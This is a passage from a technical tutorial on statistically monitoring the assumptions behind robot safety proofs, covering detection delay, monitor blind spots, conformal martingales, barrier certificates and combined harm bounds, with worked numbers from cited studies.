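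Better timing shortens the detection delay without adding probes in normal operation. The thermostat can wait six hours before the next probe when the CUSUM is at zero, and ten minutes when it is above zero. Before a fault, the sum keeps falling back to zero, so most of the time is spent in the six-hour waits. After a fault, the sum soon stays above zero and the probes come every ten minutes, so detection takes about 30 hours. The false-alarm guarantee, counted in probes, is unchanged because the timing depends only on past data.

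Lubenia and Banerjee (2026), in *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model*, prove a general result of this kind for independent observations. Their detector lets an engineer cap the share of time that each experiment runs before a change, and to first order it still has the same worst-case delay as one that always runs the best experiment. By step 50, when the change occurred in one simulated run, it had used the best experiment 6 times, compared with 49 for an ordinary CUSUM. The theory treats the waiting time as a constant that stops mattering as the run length grows, but in the thermostat example, waits at zero make up more than half of the 30 hours.

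"Best" here means best in the worst case. Lubenia and Banerjee give the example of a camera and a microphone used to detect intruders. If the faintest plausible intruder is almost invisible on camera but still audible, the microphone ranks first, even if most intruders would be easier to see than to hear.

### The safety cost of a probe

A probe works because the model and a rival predict different outcomes, so if the rival is true, the model's prediction for the probe is wrong. The safety proof may also not cover the probe, since it was about the normal policy. An engineer should therefore extend the proof to include the probes and check that they are also safe under every rival on the list. With a healthy heater, 24 minutes in a row at full power would bring the room to about 22.1 °C, so if the proof promises at most 22 °C, the probes have to be spaced out.

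On worn tyres, the car skids about twice in the 21 fast corners before the alarm. Hard braking on an empty, straight road may be a better test because no other car is nearby. If the wheels lock in 5% of such tests with good tyres and 20% with worn ones, each test yields 0.140 nats, almost as much as a fast corner. The alarm comes after about 21 tests, and the wheels lock in about four of them.

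## Changes the monitor cannot see

If a change alters nothing that the monitor records, whatever the robot does, then no probe, cleverer bet or longer run will reveal it.

### The basic limit

Call everything the monitor reads its record, including any random numbers it draws. Whether the alarm has come by step t depends only on the first t entries of the record. Suppose the old world and the new one give every possible record the same probability. Then

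P_new(τ ≤ t) = P_old(τ ≤ t) for every t,

where τ is the time of the alarm. As t grows, this becomes P_new(τ < ∞) = P_old(τ < ∞) ≤ α, so the monitor detects the change exactly as often as it raises a false alarm. With a run-length target, the mean time to an alarm is the same whether or not the world has changed. For a robust model, a single match is enough. If the new world produces the same record as any one of the allowed worlds, the alarm probability is at most α.

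If the monitor cannot see a change, the absence of an alarm is no evidence about whether the change has happened. An engineer who gave such a change a 10% probability before the run should still give it 10% after a year without an alarm.

Suppose a machine reports two binary signals, each 0 or 1 with equal probability before and after a change. The signals are independent before the change and always equal afterwards. Two monitors that each read one signal never gain evidence of the change, but a monitor that reads both can bet that they agree. Under the model they agree half the time, so a bet that pays 2 for agreement and 0 for disagreement is fair. After the change, this bet doubles the monitor's wealth at every step, to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and the alarm for α = 0.05 comes at the fifth step. But a single disagreement before the change would reduce the wealth to 0 for good, so the monitor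 should start a new sequence of bets, with a new stake, at every step. With a run length of 10,000, the alarm then comes at most 13 steps after the change.

A monitor that reads both signals still can't detect a change in how they relate unless it can bet on that relationship. The learned bets of Kurečka and colleagues depend on features of each outcome. If the only features are the two signal values, every bet is a bet on one signal multiplied by a bet on the other, and its growth rate is never positive, so the monitor also needs a feature for whether the signals agree. Checking every pair isn't always enough when there are more signals. If a third signal is 1 exactly when the first two differ, every pair still looks independent, and only a bet on all three together can grow.

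Engineers rely on independence when they install two sensors for the same job. Suppose each of a robot's two sensors misses 1% of obstacles. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same obstacle in 0.01% of cases. If mud then starts to cover both sensors at once and they miss the same 1%, joint misses become a hundred times as common, but neither sensor's own miss rate changes. The robot has no record of an obstacle that both sensors missed, but it can still notice that the sensors have stopped disagreeing. Under the model of independent misses, they disagree on about 2% of the obstacles that at least one of them detects, so 150 agreements in a row are enough for an alarm at α = 0.05.

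### What a summary loses

Most changes leave some trace in the record, but a weaker one than in the full data. Let y be a summary of the observation x, such as "slip" for a particular move from one cell to another. With p for the model's probabilities and q for those of the new world,

q(x)/p(x) = q(y)/p(y) · q(x | y)/p(x | y).

Taking logarithms and averaging over the new world gives

divergence of x = divergence of y + average divergence of x given y.

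The last term can't be negative, so a summary can't raise the KL divergence or shorten the least possible delay, which is log(1/α) divided by the divergence. The divergences with and without the summary are equal only if the likelihood ratio is the same for all observations that share a summary. The bound that Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give for conformal scores is a special case.

The next table applies the formula to an agent that is away from the ends of the windy line and chooses left or right by coin toss. The delays are for α = 0.05 and a wind that blows from the start.

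| Record | Calm line | Strong wind | Divergence per step | Least mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen action and movement | 75% success both ways | 95% right, 55% left | 0.119 | 25 steps |
| Movement only | 50% to the right | 70% to the right | 0.082 | 36 |
| Success or slip only | 75% success | 75% success | 0 | no detection |

The last row shows the cancellation that hides the wind from score-based monitors. Each step succeeds with probability 0.75 regardless of what came before, so the basic limit applies in full, even to a monitor that remembers every earlier step. This requires the agent to choose its direction by coin toss. If it strictly alternated between right and left, its success rate would alternate between 95% and 55%, and a monitor could detect the wind by comparing odd steps with even ones.

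A robust model makes the blind spot much wider. If the agent chooses left with probability ℓ, its success rate in the wind is 0.95 − 0.4ℓ, which is within the allowed range of 0.65 to 0.85 for every ℓ from 0.25 to 0.75. For any such ℓ, an allowed world without the wind would produce the same record of successes and slips.

With ℓ = 0.9, the success rate falls to 0.59, which is just outside the allowed range. The divergence from 0.65 is 0.0077 nats per step, so the best possible bet on this record needs about 390 steps. Kurečka and colleagues give about 380 for the best bets of this kind.

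The agents in their grid worlds choose directions at random. In the two-dimensional worlds, the wind hinders three of the four directions and helps one, so its effects don't fully cancel and the average success rate falls from 75% to 65%. Even so, among the grid-world runs in which the ideal monitor raised an alarm, the score-based monitor missed 93% when it used the Brier score and 66% when it used the spherical score, another common scoring rule.

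### Conformal blindness

The score-based monitor discards the direction of the move, which is obviously useful. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) shows that a conformal martingale can miss a very large change even when its score is the best one for prediction.

Each observation in the example consists of an input x and an outcome y that a forecaster wants to predict. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 1/2. Given x, the outcome y then has mean x/2 and variance 3/4. The score is the probability density of y given x, which depends only on the distance between y and x/2.

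Now suppose the means move from (0, 0) to (20, 10). The quantity y − x/2 still has an average of 10 − 20/2 = 0, and its spread hasn't changed. The scores therefore keep the same distribution, the p-values stay uniform, and no martingale built from them can detect the change. The same is true of any shift of the means along the line y = x/2.

In a simulation with 10,000 pairs before the change and 10,000 after it, the Simple Jumper's wealth declined even though the two clouds of points were completely separate. A much smaller shift, to (2, 2), moves the average of y − x/2 to 1, and in that simulation the wealth rose above 10²⁵⁵.

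The split of the divergence above explains the difference. The shift to (20, 10) provides 200 nats per pair, all of it in x. The shift to (2, 2) provides 2 nats in x and 0.67 in y given x, and the score can use only the 0.67. A shift that barely changes the distribution of y given x is also hard to detect. After a shift to (20, 10.1), a monitor using this score needs at least 450 pairs on average, although one observation of x would be enough.

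Hallberg Szabadváry points out that the change affects neither the p-values nor the forecasts. Prediction intervals built from this score still contain the outcome at the stated rate, and they are no wider than before. The forecaster's model of the world is wrong only in ways that don't affect her predictions. On this view, a conformal martingale tests for the changes that would harm the forecasts, and its failure to detect other changes is not a defect.

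A safety proof may depend on more than good forecasts. Let x be a vehicle's speed and y its braking distance, each measured in standard deviations from its usual mean, and suppose the proof requires that y exceed 3 in at most 0.2% of stops. Before the change, y exceeds 3 in 0.13% of stops. A shift in the means of (x, y) to (2, 1) lies on the invisible line and raises that rate to 2.3%. This violates the proof's requirement even though the forecaster correctly predicts the longer braking distances.

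The reply also fails when a proof concerns cases that the forecasts get right only on average. On the windy line with a coin-tossing agent, conformal p-values computed from slips stay uniform, and a forecast of 25% slips remains correct overall. But left moves now slip 45% of the time, so a proof about a stretch that the agent crosses by moving left no longer applies.

One remedy is to add a second score that responds to changes the first one misses. Hallberg Szabadváry suggests the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a pair lies from the old mean in units of the old spread. This distance jumps to about 20 after the large shift, and a weighted average of the two scores detects the change. Running a separate martingale for each of several scores would also work, but the false-alarm limit would have to be split among them.

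The added score also misses some changes, because it measures the size of an error but not its direction. Suppose a robot's position errors have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 mm per step, and a fault makes them all positive without changing their size. A monitor of absolute errors cannot detect this fault. Over 100 steps, however, the errors now add up to about 80 mm in one direction, compared with about 10 mm in either direction before the fault.

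Hallberg Szabadváry leaves open which scores allow such hidden changes, and thinks they may be rare for scores from flexible learned models. But they are easy to construct for a score that stays fixed. If two different observations have the same score, the world can start producing one in place of the other without changing the p-values. A random fault is unlikely to match the scores exactly, but an attacker who knows the score could try to.

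### Auditing the monitor's coverage

A monitor can lack a variable because its designer left it out although the robot measures it, as with the chosen action in the success record. Other variables, such as the tread depth of a tyre, go unmonitored because measuring them costs time or money. And some are missing because nobody has thought of them. Engineers can find the neglected and the expensive variables before deployment by working backwards from the proof:

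1. List every assumption of the proof, and phrase each so that data could contradict it.
2. For each assumption, name a signal whose probabilities would change if it failed, and check that the monitor reads this signal.
3. Simulate the smallest violation that would break the proof, and run the monitor on the result.
4. Record how often the alarm comes in time, next to how often it comes without any violation.

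Published proofs do not always state all their assumptions. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) collects 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control, verification and runtime assurance of physical systems run by software, and labels them with 14 types, from actuator limits and timing to faults and human behaviour. Assumptions about the model accounted for 53.8% of the labels, and those about sensing and perception for only 8.5%. Many analyses seem to take accurate sensing for granted, even when the guarantee depends on it. The count may exaggerate the gap, since Li and colleagues warn that their broadest type, "system abstraction", may have absorbed some sensing assumptions. An auditor can still use the 14 types as a checklist of what a proof might take for granted.

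Another 10% of the labels went to fixed tools such as simulators, risk maps and pre-trained networks. An outdated risk map can break a guarantee even if the model of the robot's motion is exactly right, and a monitor of the motion would not detect the problem.

Some assumptions are easy to monitor once someone has written them down. Li and colleagues cite a safety proof that holds only if at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. A counter can check this without statistics or false alarms.

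The next table shows part of an audit for the coin-tossing agent. The monitor records actions and cells. For each action, it bets that the success rate has changed, but it ignores what happened on earlier moves.

| Assumption | Simulated violation | Evidence in the record, nats per step | Evidence the monitor can collect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of moves succeed | strong wind | 0.119 | 0.119 | none needed |
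| Slips are independent | half of all slips lead straight to another, same overall rate | 0.051 | 0 | bets that use the previous outcome |
| Reported cells are correct | every report one cell too low from the start | 0 | 0 | markers on the floor |
| The emergency brake works | the brake is broken | 0 | 0 | regular brake tests |

The clustered slips would matter to a robot that falls off a ledge after three slips in a row. The probability that three given consecutive moves all end in slips is 1.6% under the model and 6.3% after the change. The record already contains evidence of this clustering, so new bets are enough to detect it. The record contains no evidence of the changes to the position sensor and the brake, so the engineer has to collect new data to detect them.

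Comparing the monitor with one that knows the simulated change separates these two problems. The ideal monitor in the experiments of Kurečka and colleagues is such a monitor. Their figures imply that in about 10% of the runs in which the model was wrong, it raised no alarm during all 10,000 steps. Better bets would have made little difference in those runs.

Runs with the violation need to be compared with undisturbed runs because a monitor can raise false alarms even when it cannot detect the violation. An alarm rate of 4% in both sets of runs suggests that the monitor cannot detect it. If the monitor raises the alarm in time in all of 300 simulated runs with the violation, the engineer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such changes.

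The simulated violations should cover every part of the list. Kurečka and colleagues distorted their models by, for example, swapping the most and least likely next states, or moving nearly all the probability to one randomly chosen state. These distortions are a useful starting set, but they all alter transition probabilities, so they can't show whether a monitor would detect a faulty sensor. The score-based monitors of Henzinger and colleagues assume that the complete state is observable, and even the weighted version can't compensate for a transition that the robot doesn't record.

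Engineers can often afford an expensive measurement if they take it rarely. Floor markers every 50 cells would reveal the position error at the first marker the robot crosses. Engineers should not schedule such measurements only for when they are convenient. If technicians inspect the tyres only on dry days, for example, their records will contain no evidence about wet days.

### Causes nobody has listed

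A monitor that tests for effects doesn't need a list of possible causes. If a magnet under the floor pulls the robot to one side, a test of the robot's moves can detect the pull even if nobody thought of magnets. Signals close to the harm, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, therefore cover more unforeseen causes than signals about particular components. Broad tests, such as conformal martingales and kernel statistics, can detect more kinds of change because they need no description of the change. But even these tests can't detect a corroding bolt before it breaks if the corrosion affects no recorded signal.

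Broad tests also have trouble with rare faults. Suppose a camera produces T normal frames, and then a share ε of its frames shows a new kind of error. As in Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's argument about short reference periods, consider a second stream that has the error from the beginning and differs from the first only in the first T frames. A test that assumes nothing about normal data has to accept the second stream as normal, so it raises an alarm on it with probability at most α. The error appears in the first T frames of that stream with probability at most Tε, so the alarm probability for the changed stream is at most α + Tε, however long the test runs. With 1,000 normal frames, an error in one frame per 100,000 and α = 0.05, this bound is 6%. A monitor with a fixed model that rules the error out would raise an alarm the first time the error appeared.

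Incident reports can identify a variable that was missing from the list, which no test can do. Each report with a new cause gives the auditor another assumption to trace and simulate. The auditor can also use the reports to estimate roughly how much is still missing. In 1953 I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, that estimates the chance of meeting a new species from the share of observations whose species has appeared only once. If 30 of 200 incidents have causes that appear only once in the file, the chance that the next incident has a new cause is about 15%.

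The estimate doesn't identify the missing causes or measure how much harm they would do, and it leaves out incidents that nobody noticed or reported. It also depends on future incidents coming from the same mix of causes as past ones, so an estimate based on summer incidents is unreliable for a fleet's first winter.

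## Combining a safety proof with a monitor of its assumptions

An anytime-valid test limits false alarms, but a robot's safety depends on missed and late alarms. To improve a safety bound, an engineer therefore also needs a limit on the monitor's detection delay for a stated class of changes.

### A bound with five terms

Consider a robot with a proven controller, a monitor, and a fallback action that takes over after an alarm. Its mission lasts n steps. Write

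- ε for the proof's bound on the chance of harm during the mission if the model holds,
- p for the chance that the world changes during the mission,
- h for the chance of harm per step after a change, while the main controller is still running,
- d for the mean detection delay and r for the number of steps it takes to switch to the fallback,
- f for the chance of harm during the fallback,
- α for the chance of a false alarm during the mission,
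- u for the share of changes that the monitor cannot see.

The chance of harm is then at most

ε + p·h·(d + r) + p·f + α·f + p·u·h·n/2.

The proof limits harm while the model holds, even in runs where the world changes later, because the robot behaves as the model predicts until the change. After a visible change, each step adds at most h times the chance that the main controller is still running. These chances sum to the mean number of steps before the fallback takes over, d + r. The fallback can cause harm after a real change or after a false alarm. After an invisible change, the main controller keeps running to the end, for n/2 steps on average if the change is equally likely at every step.

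Suppose a mission lasts 10,000 steps and the proof has ε = 10⁻⁶. The world changes with probability 10⁻³, after which the harm rate is 10⁻⁴ per step. Dividing the false-alarm limit of 10⁻³ evenly among all starting times leaves 10⁻⁷ for each. An alarm therefore needs log(10⁷) ≈ 16.1 nats of evidence, which takes about 112 steps to accumulate in the strong wind. Switching to the fallback takes 10 steps, the fallback causes harm with probability 10⁻³, and 1% of changes are invisible.

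| Source of harm | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Model holds | ε | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Change, fallback not yet running | 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ × 122 | 12.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Fallback after a change | 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Fallback after a false alarm | 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Invisible change | 10⁻³ × 0.01 × 0.5 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | | 20.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

The total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, or about twenty times the proof's figure. Without a monitor it would be 5 × 10⁻⁴, because each change would go undetected for half the mission on average. A monitor that limits false alarms but not detection delay leaves the bound at 5 × 10⁻⁴ and adds the harm from unnecessary fallbacks.

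Harm before the fallback takes over makes up 60% of the total, and invisible changes make up another 25%. A proof ten times as strong would lower the total by less than 5%, while observations with twice the information per step would lower it by 28%. Adjusting the false-alarm limit would barely lower the total, because the current limit of 10⁻³ is already close to the best one. The formula for the best limit, p · c_D / (D · c_F), gives about 7 × 10⁻⁴ when c_D is the harm rate and c_F is the fallback harm.

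Nearly all of the total is proportional to p, which neither the proof nor the monitor provides. If the world changes in 1% of missions instead of 0.1%, the total rises to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. An engineer who doesn't want to guess p can instead claim that if a visible change in the stated class occurs, it leads to harm with probability at most about 1.3%.

The class of changes matters just as much. If it includes a wind that raises the success rate of right moves only to 0.85, a monitor built for that wind needs about 540 steps, and the total rises to 6 × 10⁻⁵. The harm rate h is also a claim about the changed world, so it needs its own proof. The engineer can prove a strong result for a narrow robust model and a weaker result, such as a harm rate of at most 10⁻⁴ per step, for a wider model that includes the changes. The monitor then tests the narrow model.

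Dalrymple and colleagues' bound, (1 − ε)ⁿ, treats every model error as a loss of safety. For a 10⁻³ chance of change, it gives a risk of about 10⁻³, fifty times the total in the table. The five-term bound is lower because most changes take time to cause harm, which gives the monitor time to detect them.

So far, α covers only alarms in an unchanged world. If the monitor tests the complete model, harmless changes also trigger the fallback. If such changes occur in 1% of missions, they add 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵ to the total, increasing it by half. This is a reason to test only the assumptions the proof needs.

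### Testing the certificate instead of the model

A certificate reduces a proof about the whole future to conditions on single steps. Some of these conditions limit the certificate's value in a region, so one observation outside the limits shows a violation. The condition on the certificate's expected change is harder to check, because no single step can show that an average exceeds its limit.

Giacobbe and colleagues test this condition by betting. At each step, the monitor computes the score

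(change in the certificate − allowed expected change) / loss bound.

The loss bound is large enough to keep the score at −1 or above. If the condition holds, the expected score is at most zero. Suppose a gambler chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1 and multiplies their wealth by 1 + λ · score. Under the condition, this is at best a fair bet.

For the robot on the hill, a step forward scores −1/4 and a slip scores 3/4, so the average score is zero when a quarter of the steps are slips. On a slope where 30% of steps are slips, the best stake is about 0.27. Each slip then multiplies the wealth by 1.2, and each step forward multiplies it by 0.93. These factors are the likelihood ratios 0.30/0.25 and 0.70/0.75, so testing the certificate alone loses nothing here. The log of the wealth grows by an average of 0.0064 nats per step, and the wealth reaches 20 after about 470 steps.

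The robot may leave the hill before that. If the slip probability rises from 25% at the foot to 31% at the steepest point, crossing the hill takes about 920 steps and provides about 3.3 nats of evidence, barely more than the 3.0 needed at α = 0.05. A hill that adds twice as many slips provides about 17 nats. When Giacobbe and colleagues simulated such hills, the median delay was 441 to 670 steps, depending on how the gambler chose the stakes.

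To detect late violations, their monitor reserves part of the starting wealth to fund new gamblers at regular intervals. They prove that the chance of an alarm before the condition first fails is at most α. Because this guarantee also covers runs in which the world changes later, it is the one the combined bound needs.

They also prove a limit on the delay. Suppose the expected score is at least s at every step and no score exceeds 1. A gambler who always stakes s/2 then raises the alarm with probability at least 1 − γ within

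(8/s²) · log(1/(α · ρ · γ))

steps, where ρ is the gambler's wealth when the violation begins. For s = 0.05, ρ = 1 and α = γ = 0.05, this comes to about 19,200 steps, roughly forty times the 470 calculated for the 30% slope. The theorem is so cautious because it covers any scores between −1 and 1 and requires detection in 95% of runs, not on average. It can't guarantee detection within a mission of 10,000 steps, so an engineer would need a sharper calculation for the particular system.

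### Violations in only part of the state space

A certificate can fail in one region and hold with some margin elsewhere. A gambler who sets the stake from the average of all past scores may then have no reason to bet. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore compare three ways of weighting past scores: equally, by how recent they are, or by how close the system's state was then to its current state. The next table shows how many of 50 runs had an alarm, with the median delay in brackets if at least half of them did. The runs lasted up to 32,768 steps.

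| Fault | Steps that violate the condition | Equal weights | Recent scores | Nearby scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, heating 8% weaker | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, heating 12% weaker | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Two water tanks, bursts of inflow in 45% of steps | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Linear controller, feedback 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
| Linear controller, feedback 20% weaker | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

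Across all 18 faulty settings of these three systems, the monitor that used nearby scores raised an alarm in 84% of runs, and the others did so in less than 30%. The weak feedback fault shows that a violation at every step can still go undetected if it is small compared with the noise.

The strictness of the condition also affects how often the monitor raises an alarm. In tests with 16 learned controllers and their certificates, the monitor with nearby scores raised an alarm in 43% of faulty runs when it required only that the certificate not rise on average. Requiring the certificate to fall at one of two set rates produced alarms in 78% and 81% of the same runs. An alarm under a stricter condition is useful only if the proof depends on that condition.

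On the hill, for example, any fixed average decrease is enough to prove that the robot reaches its target with probability 1. A monitor that requires a decrease of 0.001 per step instead of 0.005 would accept every hill that adds at most 20 percentage points to the slip probability. But the proven limit on the mean travel time over a distance of 9 would rise from about 1,800 steps to about 9,000.

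### A robot arm that stops at the alarm

A barrier certificate bounds the probability that a system ever reaches an unsafe state. It is a function B of the state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and doesn't rise on average at any step. By Ville's inequality, this probability is at most the starting value of B.

The barrier is thus already a kind of wealth, but an alarm raised when it reaches 1/α times its starting value can come too late. If B starts at 0.1 and α = 0.05, the alarm threshold is 2, but the system can be unsafe as soon as B reaches 1. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, instead let a gambler bet on changes in the barrier. The payoff is 1 + λ · (change in B), with λ at most 1/B so that the wealth can't become negative. The gambler sets λ from recent changes and doesn't bet when the barrier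 has been falling.

They compared both methods on a simulated oscillator whose learned barrier was wrong from the start. With α = 0.05, the adaptive bets raised an alarm in more than 5% of runs for 79% of starting states, while the direct method did so for 24%.

For a larger test, Cao and colleagues simulated a robot arm controlled by π0.5, a pre-trained network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The arm's three tasks were opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate, and putting a wine bottle on a rack. For each task, they trained a barrier on 20 runs without faults. They counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a box around its workspace. They added six faults, which either rotated the commands (in one case with a dead zone that suppressed small movements) or pushed the hand with a constant force. They ran each fault from ten starting states per task, which gave 180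 faulty runs of up to 300 steps each. When an alarm was raised, the arm stopped and locked its brakes.

The alarm threshold could change during a run. With a threshold of 10 throughout, the false-alarm probability is at most 10% per run. A threshold that starts lower catches faults earlier but weakens this guarantee.

| Alarm threshold | Guaranteed false-alarm limit | Unsafe runs out of 180 | Completed tasks |
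|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 83 | 12 |
| Rises from 3.7 to 10 | 27% | 19 | 10 |
| 10 throughout | 10% | 40 | 10 |
| Falls from 546 to 10 | 10% | 65 | 12 |

The best-known result from this experiment, a drop from 83 unsafe runs to 19, therefore came from a monitor without the 10% limit. With the limit, 40 runs were still unsafe. None of the 30 fault-free runs raised an alarm, but 30 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 10%.

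In many of the remaining unsafe runs, the arm left the box before the monitor had accumulated enough evidence to raise an alarm. In the hardest cases, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps. In runs where the alarm came first, it preceded the exit by a median of 52 steps, which is enough time for the arm to stop, which takes ten steps.

Cao and colleagues say their monitor checks for evidence against the barrier and doesn't predict unsafe states. In another simulated oscillator, an added disturbance broke the barrier condition and the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, but no run became unsafe. Cao and colleagues leave the theory of detection delay to future work, so the count of 19 unsafe runs applies only to the six faults tested, and the combined bound can't use it as a limit for a wider class of faults.

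### Small violations can do the most harm

The barrier can provide part of the missing limit. Suppose that after a change, B rises by at most c per step on average. When the fallback takes over, the expected value of B is at most its starting value plus c · (d + r). Since B is at least 1 in unsafe states, this sum also limits the chance of harm up to that point. Here c replaces the harm rate h.

But the delay also depends on c. If the step-by-step changes in B have standard deviation σ, the best bet gains about c²/(2σ²) nats per step. An alarm that needs L nats then takes 2σ²L/c² steps, during which B rises by

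c · 2σ²L/c² = 2σ²L/c.

A smaller violation therefore does more harm before the alarm, because the delay grows faster than the harm rate shrinks. This holds until the violation is so small that the mission ends before the alarm. The worst case is c = σ · √(2L/n), for which the alarm would come just as the mission ends.

With σ = 10⁻⁴, n = 10,000 and L = 16.1, the worst violation raises B by 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ per step, which adds up to 0.057 over the mission. A violation ten times as strong triggers the alarm after about 100 steps, when B has risen by only 0.0057. So an engineer who tests the monitor only on large, obvious faults may miss the ones that contribute most to the bound. In the example with p = 10⁻³, the worst violation would contribute 5.7 × 10⁻⁵, more than the total in the table.

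### Assumptions without probabilities

Proofs also rely on assumptions about timing, sensors and components that a certificate doesn't include. Some of these assumptions rule out certain behaviour completely, so a single observation can refute them. ModelPlex, a method by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives checks for such assumptions from a verified model of a physical system. It produces a formula that relates each state to the next, together with a proof that any step satisfying the formula agrees with the model. A step that violates the formula triggers a fallback.

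*Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) adds the assumptions to the monitor as timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. The monitor gives one of four verdicts on a property: satisfied, violated, unknown, or out-of-model (the observations contradict the assumptions).

One of the paper's examples uses abstract events, which we can read as a pump running and a tank overheating. The property is that the pump runs at least once in the first 10 minutes and the tank doesn't overheat in the first 20. The assumption is that the tank never overheats in the first minute or within 10 minutes after the pump has run. If the pump runs at the start, again between minutes 6 and 7, and again between minutes 15 and 16, the monitor can report at minute 16 that the property is satisfied. It can do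 this without a thermometer because the assumption rules out overheating for all 20 minutes.

With a thermometer, the monitor could also check the assumption. If the tank overheats at minute 22, the property for the first 20 minutes is still satisfied, but the verdict becomes out-of-model. This distinguishes a broken assumption from actual harm, which a pass-or-fail verdict can't do. Without the thermometer, a false assumption can lead the monitor to report that the tank is safe while it overheats. In the combined bound, this case counts as an invisible change.

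These monitors can't detect wrong frequencies, so an engineer would run them next to a statistical test, not in place of one.

### Combining confidence in several assumptions

An operator may want to know how likely it is that the proof applies right now. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, estimate this in three steps:

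1. They verify the system under explicit assumptions and write down a logical formula that states which combinations of them are enough for safety.
2. For each assumption, they build and calibrate a monitor that estimates the probability that it holds.
3. They combine the confidences with a function that suits the formula.

Suppose a safety proof assumes good grip and a working camera, with confidences of 0.95 and 0.90. If the two are independent given the observations, the proof applies with probability 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. Without independence, the probability is at least 0.95 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.85. The difference is small for two assumptions, but for twenty assumptions at 0.95 each, the probability is 0.36 with independence and could be zero without it.

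Ruchkin and colleagues prove bounds on the calibration error of the product and of a weighted average. The average can be too high when every assumption must hold. Here a plain average gives 0.925, although the probability that both assumptions hold can't exceed 0.90. Overconfidence is the worse mistake for safety, so they introduce a separate measure of it, the largest amount by which the stated confidence exceeds the actual frequency.

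The result can be linked to the true chance of safety if the model accounts for most safe behaviour and broken assumptions usually lead to failure. These conditions keep the confidence from falling far below the true chance. A lower limit on safety doesn't need them, because the system is safe whenever the verified assumptions hold. In tests with a simulated mountain car and an underwater vehicle, the combined monitors were better calibrated than the individual ones and predicted safety violations.

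A calibrated confidence estimates the probability that an assumption is true, whereas an anytime-valid test limits the probability of a false alarm. If the assumption is true and the test starts with a wealth of 1, the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. This doesn't mean that an assumption has a 5% chance of being true when the wealth is 20. Confidence is easier for an operator to use, but its calibration depends on future conditions resembling those in the calibration data, and they may not after the world changes.

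For alarms, an engineer can instead give each assumption its own test and divide α among the tests, as when monitoring many variables. With five assumptions, this adds about 11 steps to each delay in the strong wind. The combined bound then needs a separate probability of change, harm rate and delay for each assumption.

### Objections to a monitored guarantee

Critics of formal guarantees argue that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because no list of possible changes is complete. This objection is correct for the total of 2 × 10⁻⁵, because the chance of change and the share of invisible changes are estimates that no theorem supports. If 10% of changes are invisible instead of 1%, the total rises to 6.5 × 10⁻⁵, and the monitor's record would not reveal the mistake.

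This objection is weaker against the conditional claim, which is that a change from a stated, visible class leads to harm with probability at most 1.3%. That bound depends on the wider proof, the delay limit and the safety of the fallback. Any of these can be wrong, but each is definite and can be checked. An engineer should therefore report the 1.3% figure separately from the estimated total and describe the class it covers.

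A monitor can improve a guarantee that already covers the real world, because a proof that covers every plausible change may be too weak to use on its own. In the example, the wider proof alone allows up to about a 50% chance of harm after a change at a random time. With the monitor and the fallback, the limit is 1.3%. Both limits are guaranteed for the same wide class of worlds, and the second is lower because it applies to a robot that can change its behaviour. The monitor is then part of the system that the proof describes. This answers another objection, that the monitor has nothing to detect if the proof covers the real world, and that there was no guarantee if it doesn't.

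The objection is stronger when harm comes quickly. If the harm rate after a change is 0.01 per step instead of 0.0001, up to about 70% of runs with a change end in harm during the 122 steps before the fallback takes over. If more room or better observations can't solve this, the engineer needs a controller that stays safe through the change without relying on an alarm.

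## What the system should do after an alarm

An alarm shows that the model is wrong, but choosing a safe response also requires a model. Zou (2026) points out in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that a car that detects failing visibility must also determine what this means for safe operation. Even stopping can cause harm, for example when a robot is balancing or carrying a load (*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, 2026).

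After an alarm, the system usually switches to a fallback that relies on fewer and weaker assumptions than the main controller. For example, a robot might stop and set its parking brake, because proving that the brake will hold requires only a limit on the slope. A proof about the robot's route may require the success probability of every move.

The change that caused the alarm may also have invalidated the fallback's assumptions. Suppose the line ends in a drop on the right, and the fallback is to retreat ten cells to the left. In the wind this takes about 100 steps instead of 20. So the engineer has to prove that the fallback is safe in a wider model, in which left moves may succeed as little as 55% of the time.

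The agent can check some of these assumptions against the data that raised the alarm. If its first 13 right moves all succeed, a monitor built for the strong wind raises the alarm at α = 0.05. A confidence sequence with an error probability of 0.05 then excludes every success probability below about 0.65 for right moves, so the agent can use a fallback that needs them to succeed 60% of the time. But the retreat depends on left moves, and the 13 right moves provide no evidence about those. The agent has to try some left moves before it needs them. A second monitor can test the wider model and trigger a more basic fallback if that model also fails.

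### A simpler controller takes over

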